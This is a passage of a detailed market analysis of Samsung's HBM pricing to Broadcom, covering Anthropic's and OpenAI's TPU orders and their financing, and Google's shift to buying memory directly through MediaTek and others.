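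The best argument for the report is the length of the agreement. Samsung and Broadcom could not sensibly have fixed a dollar price in 2026 for memory they would trade in 2030, when the market might have doubled or collapsed and the product would be several years newer. They could instead have agreed on a simple rule, such as "the same price as Nvidia." That would protect Broadcom from paying more than its main competitor while still letting Samsung raise prices every year. The timing also fits, because Samsung was negotiating 2027 HBM prices with its customers in the same weeks it was supposed to turn the MOU into contracts.

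Such a rule would be awkward to apply. Broadcom would need to check what Nvidia pays, probably through an independent auditor, because Samsung could hardly show one customer another's contract. The companies would also have to agree on which products to compare once Nvidia moves to custom HBM. Large buyers and sellers can solve these problems, but MPAK mentions no clause of this kind.

Samsung's profit on the foundry work is still unlikely to cover a large discount on memory. At a 20% profit margin, which is generous for a business with a history of losses, foundry sales of $2 to $4 billion a year would earn Samsung $400 to $800 million, enough to cover a discount of only 1 to 2% on Broadcom's memory.

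Broadcom may not have needed a concession. If Samsung was already charging Broadcom and Nvidia similar prices in 2025, equal prices in October 2026 would continue a pattern that predates the MOU. This explanation requires the fewest assumptions, but it relies on one sentence in Chosun Biz about Samsung's prices, and Samsung's negotiating position had changed completely by 2026.

A price from the 2027 round expires at the end of that year, and Broadcom would then have to negotiate again. A rule in a contract based on the MOU could instead last through 2030 and would apply to the HBM4E and later memory in future TPUs.

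## The TPU orders that Broadcom has to fill

Broadcom's memory needs through 2030 depend largely on Anthropic. In September 2026, Broadcom described demand for about 30 gigawatts of custom AI chips over its next two fiscal years, half of it from Anthropic. MPAK's forecast of very large TPU sales in 2027 therefore depends mostly on whether Anthropic can pay for the chips and find powered buildings to run them in.

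### How Anthropic's order grew

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tan named Anthropic in December 2025 as the customer behind a $10 billion order for Google's TPUs. Broadcom then raised its figures for Anthropic several times.

| Date | Capacity for Anthropic | Where Broadcom gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | more than 3 GW in 2027 | earnings call |
| April 2026 | about 3.5 GW, beginning in 2027 | securities filing |
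| June 2026 | over 1 GW in 2026; another 5 GW, beginning in 2027 | earnings call |
| September 2026 | 1 GW in 2026; another 5 GW in 2027; 10 GW more in 2028 | earnings call |

Broadcom has given two sizes for the April agreement. In a filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, Broadcom said Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity through the company. This was in addition to the gigawatt already due in 2026 under an agreement with Google Cloud, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. In June, Broadcom told investors that the April agreement covered 5 gigawatts, according to AllMind AI's transcript, *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call*. The other 1.5 gigawatts may be TPUs that Anthropic rents from Google, or the companies may have enlarged the deal. Anthropic (2026)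 promised only "multiple gigawatts" starting in 2027, so its announcement doesn't explain the difference.

The schedule also became more ambitious. In June, deployment of the 5 gigawatts was to begin in 2027 and could have taken several years. By September, Tan expected Anthropic to deploy all 5 gigawatts in 2027.

### Yearly additions or running totals

On Broadcom's September call, Tan said Anthropic would add "another" 5 gigawatts in 2027 and "an incremental 10 gigawatts" in 2028, according to Statementdog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. When an analyst asked whether the 10 gigawatts included Google, Tan replied that they were for Anthropic alone. Anthropic would then have about 1 gigawatt at the end of 2026, 6 a year later and 16 at the end of 2028. TrendForce's *Broadcom Targets $115B AI Revenue in FY27, Nearly 2X FY26* (2026), citing Reuters, gave Anthropic's deployments as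 "more than 10 GW" through 2028, which reads like a running total rather than the addition for one year.

An exchange later in the call supports this reading. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, added up the plans of all Broadcom's customers and got roughly 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028. Tan agreed that demand came to 30. If Anthropic's 10 gigawatts for 2028 were a running total, the company would add only 4 that year, and the sum for all customers would be about 24. So MPAK's figures of 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028 are right as yearly additions.

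Not all of these orders are firm. In June, Broadcom described OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts for 2027 as a "contractual commitment", but for Anthropic's 10 gigawatts in 2028, Tan claimed only "clear line of sight". Even under the April agreement, Anthropic's use of the expanded capacity depends on its continued commercial performance, as Verdict noted from the filing.

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing has the best evidence of a binding commitment. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story published two days before MPAK's article, says Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity. Neither company has said how many gigawatts the lease covers. A financing deal in June 2026 raised $35 billion for 1 gigawatt of TPUs, and at that price $125.2 billion would pay for 3.6 gigawatts. This estimate is rough, since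 rent includes interest and the owner may be able to resell the chips, but it is close to the 3.5 gigawatts in the April filing. The lease probably covers much of Anthropic's 2027 plan and little or none of its 2028 plan.

Anthropic may have committed to more TPUs through Google's cloud. It owes Google at least $121.3 billion for cloud services whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Some of that capacity will presumably run on TPUs, and Broadcom would count those chips as sales to Google.

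### Broadcom's revenue forecast

Broadcom expects AI chip revenue of $58 billion in fiscal 2026, about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. AI revenue reached $16.7 billion in the quarter it reported in September, more than three times as much as a year earlier, and Broadcom expected $21.7 billion in the next one. Its fiscal year ends around the start of November, and it published the previous year's final results on December 11, so the September forecast is probably still the latest. Amie Thuener, the finance chief, said Broadcom did not intend to update its forecasts for fiscal 2027 and 2028 every quarter.

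Tan said Broadcom had secured the supplies for both years. In the transcript he is also highly confident that Broadcom "won't ship $350 billion" of AI chips over the two years. This is almost certainly a transcription error for "will ship", because he was defending the two forecasts, which add up to $345 billion.

The forecast covers networking equipment as well as custom AI chips, which Broadcom calls XPUs. In the September report, custom chips made up 73% of its AI revenue and networking equipment made up the rest. Tan expects both to grow at about the same rate. If the split holds, $115 billion of AI revenue in 2027 would include about $84 billion from custom chips.

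The number of gigawatts behind the forecast is harder to work out. Rasgon divided Broadcom's forecast by its customers' plans and got $11 to $12 billion of revenue per gigawatt. Tan took this as proof that custom chips cost less than half as much as GPUs. But the investors in the June financing are paying $35 billion for a gigawatt, about three times as much. Part of that money may go to Google or to equipment that other companies supply. Broadcom may also expect to ship far fewer than 30 gigawatts, which would raise the revenue from each one. Tan conceded that the forecast was based on "somewhat less" than 30 but did not say how much less.

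At $11.5 billion per gigawatt, Broadcom's 2027 forecast implies 10 gigawatts of chips, but at $35 billion it implies only 3.3. Either would be a large increase over 2026, but 10 gigawatts would require three times as much HBM as 3.3.

### Chips for OpenAI and Meta

Broadcom buys HBM for TPUs and for other customers' chips. OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, began shipping in the summer of 2026, and Meta's MTIA was due to follow in the autumn.

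| Customer | Chip | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | TPU 8i in 2027 | 5 GW | 10 GW |
| Google | TPU 8i and later generations | tens of billions of dollars a year | tens of billions of dollars a year |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño, then its successor | 1.3 GW | more than 5 GW |
| Meta | three generations of MTIA | part of 3 GW through 2028 | part of 3 GW through 2028 |
| All six customers | | about 10 GW | about 20 GW |

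Anthropic accounts for 15 of the planned 30 gigawatts, OpenAI for 6.3 and Meta for 3, which leaves a little under 6 for Google and two customers that Tan did not discuss in detail. TPUs therefore make up between half and 70% of the total. Google's share looks small for the company that owns the TPU design, but Google also gets TPUs through MediaTek. Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked why Google was not taking more chips from Broadcom despite being short of capacity, but Tan did not answer that part of the question.

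Tan expects Anthropic to become Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer in 2027 and OpenAI the second-largest in 2028. Broadcom's memory needs, which once depended mainly on Google, will then depend on two young companies that, unlike Google, have to raise outside money to pay for their chips.

### Broadcom's memory needs beside Nvidia's

In August 2025, Patel and colleagues ranked Broadcom second to Nvidia among HBM buyers for 2027. Both companies' plans have grown a great deal since then, and Nvidia still seems far ahead, judging by revenue. Its latest quarterly data-centre revenue, $107.6 billion, was about five times the AI revenue Broadcom expected for nearly the same three months.

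Comparing revenue exaggerates the difference in memory, however, because Nvidia charges much more per gigawatt. Rasgon contrasted Broadcom's $11 to $12 billion per gigawatt with about $40 billion at its competitors, though the transcript marks that number as uncertain. The table converts one quarter's revenue into gigawatts and applies Samsung's reported shares of the HBM supply: 30% of Nvidia's HBM4, and 60% of the HBM for Google's TPUs in 2025.

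| | Nvidia | Broadcom, at $11.5 billion per GW | Broadcom, at $35 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the quarter | $107.6 billion | $21.7 billion | $21.7 billion |
| Implied capacity | 2.7 GW | 1.9 GW | 0.6 GW |
| Samsung's share of the HBM | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Capacity that uses Samsung's HBM | 0.8 GW | 1.1 GW | 0.4 GW |

Nvidia still buys more memory overall, between 1.4 and 4.3 times as much as Broadcom. But from Samsung, Broadcom could be buying anywhere from half as much as Nvidia to 40% more. The calculation assumes that both companies' chips need the same amount of memory per gigawatt and that Samsung's shares of their supply have not changed, so it gives only an order of magnitude. Still, it suggests that Samsung could be charging the two companies equal prices for similar quantities, even without a sudden jump in TPU orders.

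Anthropic's 2027 order alone would take a noticeable part of the world's HBM. If each TPU 8i draws 1 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, five gigawatts would run 2.5 to 5 million chips, with 20 to 40 million memory stacks. At 36 gigabytes each, these stacks would hold 0.72 to 1.44 billion gigabytes. Goldman Sachs's 2027 forecast of $116 billion in HBM spending at $17 a gigabyte implies a market of 6.8 billion gigabytes, so Anthropic's TPUs would need 11 to 21% of it.

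If the rest of Broadcom's 10 gigawatts needed as much memory per gigawatt, its customers would require 21 to 42% of the market. The upper end is hard to reconcile with Nvidia being the largest buyer and with the needs of everyone else, including AMD and Amazon. Either Broadcom's chips need less memory per gigawatt than assumed here, or some of the 10 gigawatts will arrive late.

### The $35 billion financing

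Anthropic does not have the cash to buy gigawatts of chips outright. In June 2026 Broadcom set up a financing programme with Apollo and Blackstone, two large investment firms, and closed a first deal of $35 billion for 1 gigawatt of TPUs. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor site's account based on earlier reports, describes the arrangement, which works as follows:

1. A company created for the deal borrows about $36 billion by selling three classes of notes, for roughly $6 billion, $25 billion and $4.5 billion.
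2. It uses the money to buy TPUs.
3. It leases the TPUs to Anthropic, for data centres reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.
4. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders over time.
5. Broadcom supports the chips' residual value, meaning what they would still be worth if the lenders had to recover their money from them.

The fifth step makes the loan possible. Epoch AI explains that a long lease fixes what Anthropic has to pay and when, but lenders still have to judge whether it will pay. Anthropic has grown very fast and has no long record of steady cash flow. Broadcom and Google have longer histories and more varied businesses, so their commitments reassure lenders.

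Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the lenders were still owed $25 billion, and the used chips sold for $10 billion. Without a guarantee, the lenders would lose $15 billion. If Broadcom had guaranteed that the chips would be worth $20 billion, it would pay $10 billion and the lenders would lose $5 billion. A glut of AI chips would make Broadcom both more likely to pay and likely to pay more, because Anthropic would be most likely to default when used chips were hardest to sell.

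Broadcom's maximum exposure on the first deal is about $29 billion, according to an analyst who took the figure from its quarterly filing, and Thuener confirmed it. This is 83% of the $35 billion and more than the $24 billion in cash Broadcom held at the time, although the company generated $13.7 billion of free cash flow in a single quarter. Thuener described such guarantees as "modest" and low-risk. The Information called the deal a risky move to boost demand for Broadcom's chips and pointed out that Nvidia, which has made similar arrangements, has more money.

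Broadcom wants to expand the programme to support more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. The two companies plan to deploy about 22 gigawatts from 2026 through 2028, so the programme would have to finance nearly all of it. At $35 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed each gigawatt on the same terms as the first, its exposure could reach $580 billion before any repayments. Thuener declined to give a maximum and said Broadcom would consider each deal separately.

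The known financing so far is much smaller. In August Broadcom was in talks with Apollo and Blackstone to raise more than $60 billion of further debt, according to *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026). At the June price, that would pay for about 1.7 gigawatts, compared with the 6.3 gigawatts that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to add in 2027.

### Broadcom's own loan to Anthropic

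Broadcom itself has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of the $125.2 billion TPU lease. The agreement took effect on March 31, 2026, a week before the companies announced their expanded partnership. Anthropic can use the loan only to pay the rent it owes Broadcom and cannot draw it in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). In practice, Broadcom would accept Anthropic's notes instead of money for part of the rent.

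The notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period. The interest is added to the debt every quarter. A $10 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to $15.6 billion at the lower rate and $19 billion at the higher one. Broadcom can pass the lending to a financing partner, and the notes can be converted into Anthropic shares. Anthropic did not expect to sell any before its stock market listing.

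This arrangement makes large TPU volumes weaker evidence of demand than they would be if Anthropic were paying cash. Broadcom may also wait years for some of its rent, while Samsung will want payment for memory when it delivers the stacks, and possibly a deposit before that. A good memory price would reduce the amount Broadcom has to fund in the meantime.

Anthropic may have limited access to the loan when it most needs the money. KSL describes a warning in the prospectus that certain defaults could make much of the lease payable immediately and also restrict Anthropic's use of the $42 billion to pay it. Anthropic also disclosed that Broadcom's role as both supplier and lender creates potential conflicts of interest.

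### Whether Anthropic can afford the plan

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that pace, its annual revenue would be $68 billion. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 30. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing or raise more money to meet the first year's obligations.

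Anthropic has been growing fast enough to make that plausible. Its third-quarter revenue exceeded its revenue for the entire first half of the year, which was $16.3 billion. Its operating loss is also a sign of real demand, because Anthropic blamed the loss on $5 billion of short-term computing, which a company with spare capacity would not have bought.

The 2028 plan requires much more. Tan justified the financing by saying that an AI lab could earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt. At that rate, Anthropic would need $480 billion of annual revenue from 16 gigawatts of TPUs, seven times its third-quarter pace, not counting the computing it rents from Amazon and Microsoft. It could buy the chips while earning less per gigawatt, but lenders would have less reason to finance them.

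### Substrates, packaging and power

Even with the money in place, Broadcom needs every component at the same time. TrendForce reported that Broadcom expected substrates to be a particular constraint in 2027. Broadcom and a partner are building a substrate factory in Singapore that should start production in fiscal 2027. This appears to be the joint venture in which Taiwan's Powertech Technology plans to invest $400 million. The venture will specialise in very fine wiring that connects a chip to contacts beyond its edges.

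TSMC is also short of capacity for its most advanced chips and for CoWoS, its method of joining a processor and its memory stacks in one package. Samsung's HBM cannot relieve either shortage. If Broadcom had enough memory for 10 gigawatts of TPUs but enough substrates for only 8, it could ship only 8 gigawatts and would have paid for memory it could not yet use. A larger memory contract raises TPU output only if the other supplies grow too.

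Finished chips then need a building with electricity and cooling. Tan said Broadcom always had to consider whether customers could install the chips on time. Anthropic depends heavily on other companies for these buildings. By June 30 it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). A delay at one of its landlords could leave TPUs without a place to run.

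Arya raised a related risk on the September call. The cloud companies and investors who provide the buildings may have their own views about which chips go into them, and some have ties to Nvidia. Tan accepted that Anthropic and OpenAI rely on them for now, but expected both to run their own data centres as soon as they could. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing includes plans to do so.

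These limits constrain 2028 more than 2027. By September, Broadcom had secured supplies for its $115 billion forecast, and much of Anthropic's 2027 capacity appears to be under contract. TPU shipments will therefore probably increase greatly in 2027, even if Anthropic gets less than 5 gigawatts. The 10 gigawatts for 2028 depend on buildings, loans and revenue that mostly don't exist yet.

### Anthropic's plan for its own chip

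Anthropic may eventually replace some of its TPUs with a custom AI chip. The Information reported that the company was in talks to have Samsung manufacture one, but no specifications, volume or launch date have become public.

Anthropic's own chip is unlikely to affect the 2027 TPU orders. Tan said that OpenAI had been working towards its own chips for two or three years, and Jalapeño began shipping only in 2026. If Anthropic takes as long, a chip it started in 2026 would arrive in 2028 or 2029, when Broadcom expects its largest deliveries of TPUs. Samsung could then supply both the processor and its memory, and earn money from Anthropic's growth without selling HBM through Broadcom. Anthropic could also use the prospect of its own chip to negotiate lower TPU prices long before the chip was ready.

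## How AMD, Amazon and Google buy memory

Comparing Broadcom's price with what other customers pay Samsung would show whether it is special. None of those other prices is public, but how AMD, Amazon and Google buy memory is better documented. AMD sells AI processors on the open market, as Nvidia does, but in much smaller numbers. Amazon buys HBM for chips it designs and uses itself. Google has mostly left the buying to Broadcom but has been taking over part of it since late 2026.

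### AMD gets supply, with a condition

In 2026 Samsung and AMD signed a memorandum of understanding covering HBM4 for AMD's next AI processor, the MI455X, and ordinary DRAM for its next server processors. *AMD Finally Secures Samsung's HBM4 Supply Following NVIDIA's Footsteps* quotes Samsung's description of the deal, which gives no price or quantity. According to Chosun Biz, which the article cites, Samsung reportedly tied the deal to making some of AMD's advanced AI chips in its own foundry, though the details are unclear. Samsung was able to ask for this because memory was scarce and Nvidia had already reserved HBM4 for its Rubin systems.

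Broadcom's July memorandum also combined memory and foundry work, so Samsung seems to routinely ask its HBM customers for foundry orders. AMD's foundry orders look like a condition for getting memory at all, and there is no sign that AMD got a discount in return. That makes it less likely that Broadcom's foundry orders earned it an unusually low memory price.

SemiAnalysis judged in April that AMD does not get Nvidia's preferential DRAM prices. It called AMD "structurally more exposed" to rising memory costs, Tom's Hardware reported, because AMD's processors generally carry more memory and AMD sells far fewer of them. The amount of memory can affect a processor's cost more than the price per stack does. If Nvidia paid $550 for each of eight stacks, it would spend $4,400 per processor. A competitor that used twelve stacks and paid 10% more for each would spend $7,260. Of the $2,860 difference,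 only $660 would come from the higher price.

Samsung's price for AMD would be a good test of MPAK's argument, because AMD is a smaller customer. The SemiAnalysis finding is weak evidence that larger customers pay less, since it concerns DRAM in general and predates Samsung's 2027 price round.

Meritz Securities, a South Korean broker, asked its industry contacts in August how much HBM the largest buyers planned to take in 2028. AMD planned for 10 billion gigabits and Nvidia for 30 billion, according to *2028년 HBM 벌써 동났다?* (박, 2026).

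AMD can also limit its bill by using less memory. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that AMD could adjust the amount in a processor where more memory would do little to lower a customer's total costs. Nvidia, a larger buyer, is considering the same thing. It had planned up to a terabyte of HBM for each Rubin Ultra processor, but 권 (2026) reported in August, in *HBM 공급난에 엔비디아·AMD 사양 조정…삼성·SK 몸값 더 오르나*, that some prototypes have 192 or 256 gigabytes.

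### Amazon leaves out the middleman

Amazon designs its Trainium AI chips in-house with help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI. These firms reportedly do not buy the memory. Patel and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that Amazon buys HBM directly, which lowers its cost, and that it was becoming one of the largest HBM customers.

The saving comes from avoiding a design partner's markup. Amazon also runs the chips in its own data centres, so if a memory maker lowers its price, Amazon keeps the whole reduction unless it lowers its prices for cloud customers. AMD sells its processors to other companies, so it has to decide how much of a saving to pass on to them.

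In return, Amazon takes on risks that a design partner would otherwise carry. Suppose it buys 8 million stacks at $500 each for a million chips, and the chips arrive six months late. Amazon has $4 billion tied up in memory it cannot use, which costs $160 million at 8% annual interest. A partner charging a 15% markup would have added $600 million to the same order. Buying directly is still cheaper here, but it would not be if Amazon cancelled the chip and had to sell the memory at a large loss.

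A company that buys memory directly must also find a supplier willing to sell it. Dataconomy's *Google fires senior procurement team over impossible HBM supply crunch* (December 2025) reported that Microsoft, Google and Meta had stationed purchasing executives in South Korea. A Microsoft executive reportedly broke off talks with SK hynix after the supplier said it could not meet Microsoft's conditions. Industry sources said large technology companies were placing open-ended orders for whatever memory was available, at any price. Even the richest customers could not just order the memory they wanted, which is why a company might pay Broadcom to get it for them.

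### What Broadcom earns on memory

Broadcom has traditionally sold Google finished chips, with design work, packaging and memory included in the price. The industry calls this arrangement turnkey. Counterpoint Research estimates that the price includes a 15 to 20% markup on HBM.

If Samsung lowers its price to Broadcom, Broadcom's contract with its customer determines who benefits. Suppose Broadcom buys a stack for $600 and charges $720 for it, and Samsung then cuts its price to $500.

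| Terms between Broadcom and its customer | Customer pays per stack | Broadcom keeps per stack |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | $720 | $120 |
| After it, with a fixed price of $720 | $720 | $220 |
| With a fixed fee of $120 | $620 | $120 |
| With the saving split equally | $670 | $170 |
| With a 20% markup on cost | $600 | $100 |

The customer saves nothing under a fixed price, but under a percentage markup it saves $120, which is more than Samsung's price cut, and Broadcom earns $20 less. If Counterpoint is right that Broadcom charges a percentage, matching Nvidia's price would not by itself increase Broadcom's profit on each stack. It would help Broadcom mainly by making its chips cheaper and easier to sell. Neither Broadcom nor Google has published the terms, and an estimate of "15 to 20%" could also be the average result of a more complicated formula.

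Broadcom also earns more from a percentage markup when memory prices rise. The markup comes to $72 to $96 a stack at the average 2026 price of $481, and $160 to $213 at the $1,066 that TrendForce forecasts for 2027. For a chip with eight stacks, it would rise from at most $770 to at least $1,279. Broadcom would have to put up more money for each order, but buying the memory would take hardly any more work. The shortage therefore gave Google a growing reason to buy the memory itself.

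### The November report on Google

On November 20, 2026, Chinese financial media reported that Google was moving to buy HBM for its TPUs directly. The fullest account is 东方财富网's *谷歌将绕过博通直接采购HBM 降成本需求或将压制内存厂商利润* (2026), a story from the news service 财联社. 新浪网's *谷歌将绕过博通直接采购HBM，降成本需求或将压制内存厂商利润* (2026) is a shorter version published the same afternoon. Both cite unnamed "reports", and the original has not been found. Its details about SK hynix and Samsung suggest that it may have come from a Korean newspaper, but this is unconfirmed.

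The November story's sourcing looks as thin as MPAK's, but its main claim has much better support. Counterpoint Research wrote in April that Google was bringing HBM procurement in-house, starting with TPU 8t. David Wu, a research associate at the firm, said the cost of buying HBM through Broadcom was Google's main reason for working with MediaTek. The November story repeats part of Counterpoint's description of that partnership.

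Google's interest in leaving Broadcom is older still. Ma reported in The Information's *To Reduce AI Costs, Google Wants to Ditch Broadcom* that Google executives had discussed dropping the company as early as 2027 to save billions of dollars. Broadcom told investors in June 2026 that Google was "looking for other suppliers", according to TrendForce's *Marvell, AMD Reportedly Shake Up Google TPU Race*.

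The November story adds an estimate from the investment bank Bernstein that the new way of buying could save Google about $50 billion over the life of its TPU products. The savings would come from both lower fees to design companies and cheaper memory, and Google could spend the money on more TPUs.

Meritz's survey makes the estimate that Google would save $50 billion look reasonable over several years. If all of the saving came from avoiding a 15 to 20% markup, Google would have to buy $250 to $333 billion of HBM, more than all customers together are likely to spend in 2027. Google planned to buy 20 billion gigabits, or 2.5 billion gigabytes, in 2028. At TrendForce's 2027 price this would cost $74 billion, and the markup on it would be $11 to $15 billion. At that rate, Google would save $50 billion in three and a half to four and a half years, and sooner if design fees fell too.

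According to the two Chinese headlines, Google's change will reduce the memory makers' profits. Industry sources told 财联社 that a customer that directly controls its memory purchases has more reason to bargain hard over prices and contract terms. One said that suppliers had more bargaining power for now, but that some long-term contracts already cap prices and buyers would gain power over time.

The South Korean news agency Newspim concluded the opposite in October about Anthropic, which had begun obtaining HBM-equipped hardware directly. Newspim wrote in its headline that this would strengthen Samsung's and SK hynix's position in price talks. That is probably right in a shortage, because Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI would bid against each other for the same stacks if they bought separately instead of through Broadcom as one large customer. Once supply catches up, a buyer like Google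 could bargain harder than Broadcom did, because it keeps every dollar it saves.

### Which chips would still use Broadcom's price

The November story does not make clear whether Google will buy memory for all its TPUs or only for those it develops with MediaTek. If Google buys it only for the MediaTek TPUs, little has changed since April, and Broadcom still buys the memory for Ironwood and TPU 8i. If Google buys it for all TPUs, it would also supply Broadcom with memory, or pay for it separately, for the chips Broadcom works on.

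| Chip | Google's design partner | Buyer of the HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Ironwood and TPU 8i, for Google | Broadcom | Broadcom, or Google under the broader reading |
| TPU 8i, for Anthropic | Broadcom | Broadcom |
| TPU 8t | MediaTek | Google |
| TPU 8e, the successor to TPU 8t | MediaTek | probably Google |
| Later TPUs | Broadcom and others | not known |

Even if Google bought all of its own memory, Broadcom's price would still matter to Anthropic, and to OpenAI and Meta, which also get their chips through Broadcom. The October agreement would no longer cover Google's large purchases, but it would still cover those for Anthropic, the biggest customer.

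Anthropic is also trying to buy more directly. Its prospectus describes a strategy called Anthropic Direct, under which it leases AI processors, HBM and related equipment itself and signs separate contracts for data-centre space. It expects to put $451.6 billion into computing and infrastructure by the end of 2030, 东方财富网 reported. But Anthropic is leasing equipment that contains HBM rather than buying the memory itself. Under its $125.2 billion lease, it deals with Broadcom, and Broadcom or another supplier still has to get the memory from Samsung. Newspim's headline calls this "direct trade" in memory, which overstates what the lease covers.

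Google also seems to be shifting its orders towards the chips whose memory it buys itself. On the same day as the direct-purchase story, the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo said Google had cut 2027 shipments of TPU 8i by about a million, or 20% (东方财富网, *郭明錤：谷歌已削减了2027年博通设计的TPU 8i系列出货量约100万台*, 2026). Most of the cut falls on a more expensive version, the 8i Max. Google planned to take more of the TPU 8t instead, but had not settled the details. Kuo attributed the change to Google prioritizing model development while chips and electricity are scarce, and did not mention memory prices.

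A million TPU 8i need 8 million stacks of HBM, which Broadcom would no longer buy for Google. If Broadcom's price from Samsung depends on volume, buying less could weaken its claim to that price. The change also counts against MPAK's inference about TPU sales, because Google can order more TPUs while Broadcom buys less memory for it.

Kuo's cut from 5 million chips to 4 million may not reduce Broadcom's total purchases, however. If the original 5 million included Anthropic's chips, 4 million would barely cover both companies, because Anthropic's 5 gigawatts alone could require 2.5 to 5 million. If the 5 million were all for Google, Anthropic might take some of the million that Google gave up.

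### Whether Google could match the price

Google can save money by buying memory directly from Samsung even if it pays more than Nvidia does. If Nvidia and Broadcom both paid $1,066 for a stack, Broadcom would charge Google $1,226 to $1,279 after adding its markup. If Samsung charged Google 10% more than Broadcom, Google would pay $1,173 and save $53 to $107 a stack. Buying directly stops making sense only when the extra amount Google pays over Broadcom's price, plus what it spends on staff, deposits and unused stock, exceeds Broadcom's markup.

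This may be one reason Broadcom would want parity. Any reduction it gets from Samsung and passes on makes the bundle more competitive with buying directly. No source says Broadcom negotiated with this in mind, but Google's plans for TPU 8t were public six months before MPAK's article.

Google has a good chance of getting a price close to Broadcom's. It has the cash for large advance payments, and the *Seoul Economic Daily* named it among the customers with long-term Samsung contracts. According to the November story, SK hynix has also proposed developing custom HBM with Google for future TPUs, while Samsung is looking for opportunities through Broadcom. Google could use SK hynix's offer to bargain with Samsung, but a custom design would make it harder to switch suppliers later.

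Google's volume would also help. Its planned 20 billion gigabits for 2028 is twice AMD's figure and two-thirds of Nvidia's. Shilov (2026), in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*, reported one analyst's forecast that Google could overtake Nvidia in number of chips. Nvidia's chips may each carry more memory, but a customer of Google's size could reasonably ask for the same terms.

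Broadcom's plan was the largest in the Meritz survey, at 35 to 40 billion gigabits. That is enough for 15 to 17 million chips with 288 gigabytes each, which fits the 20 gigawatts Tan described for 2028 if each chip draws a little over a kilowatt. If Broadcom does buy more HBM than Nvidia in 2028, paying the same price will not be a special deal, and it could ask for a lower one.

These plans probably overstate what the companies will buy. Together with AMD's and Nvidia's, they come to 95 to 100 billion gigabits, 1.7 to 1.8 times what research firms expected the market to supply. In a shortage, buyers often ask for more than they need because they expect to receive only part of it. Some stacks may also be counted twice, if Google now includes the memory for certain TPUs in its plans and Broadcom still does too. Samsung can tell real demand from duplicate orders only when a buyer signs a binding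 contract and pays a deposit.

### MediaTek, Marvell and the rest of the bundle

Google is taking other jobs away from Broadcom besides memory. For TPU 8t, Google designs the part that does the calculations, and MediaTek provides the I/O die, a separate piece of silicon that moves data in and out of the chip. Counterpoint expects shipments of TPU 8t and 8e to grow from about 400,000 in 2026 to nearly 5 million in 2028. MediaTek would then have 26% of the market for custom AI server chips, second to Broadcom. MediaTek has never confirmed that Google is its customer. Its own target is 15 to 20% of the market in 2027.

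Google may take packaging out of the bundle too. It has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028 because TSMC's packaging lines are sold out through 2027 (James, 2026, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*). SK hynix is testing whether its HBM works with Intel's method. Counterpoint sees Intel's packaging as the main risk in MediaTek's forecast. In April, Intel's process was still being qualified for TPU 8e, and mass production was not planned before late 2027. If the process produces too many defective packages, Google may be unable to join its memory and processors.

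Google has also hired Marvell, an American chip designer. Reuters, cited by TrendForce, reported that the agreement could bring Marvell about $120 billion in revenue through its fiscal year 2033 and gives Google an option on a stake worth up to $12.2 billion. The Decoder's *Google plans nearly two million new AI chips* describes one planned product as a "memory processing unit" and links Google's interest in Marvell to Broadcom's high fee for each TPU. Analysts cited by Tom's Hardware think AMD could also help design a tenth-generation TPU, which would combine Google's technology with ordinary processor cores.

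The buyer of the HBM for these later chips will matter as much to the October agreement as the chips' designer. Broadcom has a long-term agreement to develop and supply future TPUs, but it has published no commitment to buy their memory as well. Samsung expects its partnership with Broadcom to run through 2030, by which time Google could be buying most of its HBM itself.

### How much Broadcom stands to lose

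Analysts agree that Broadcom will lose some of Google's business but differ on how much this matters. William Kerwin of Morningstar thought Google was adding suppliers faster than expected, and that Broadcom might end up with a more even share of TPU work instead of the majority Morningstar had forecast. Still, he saw the Marvell deal more as a sign that the TPU market was growing than as a direct threat. Broadcom's sales could rise even with a smaller share if the market becomes much bigger. Counterpoint expects Broadcom to remain the largest supplier in 2028.

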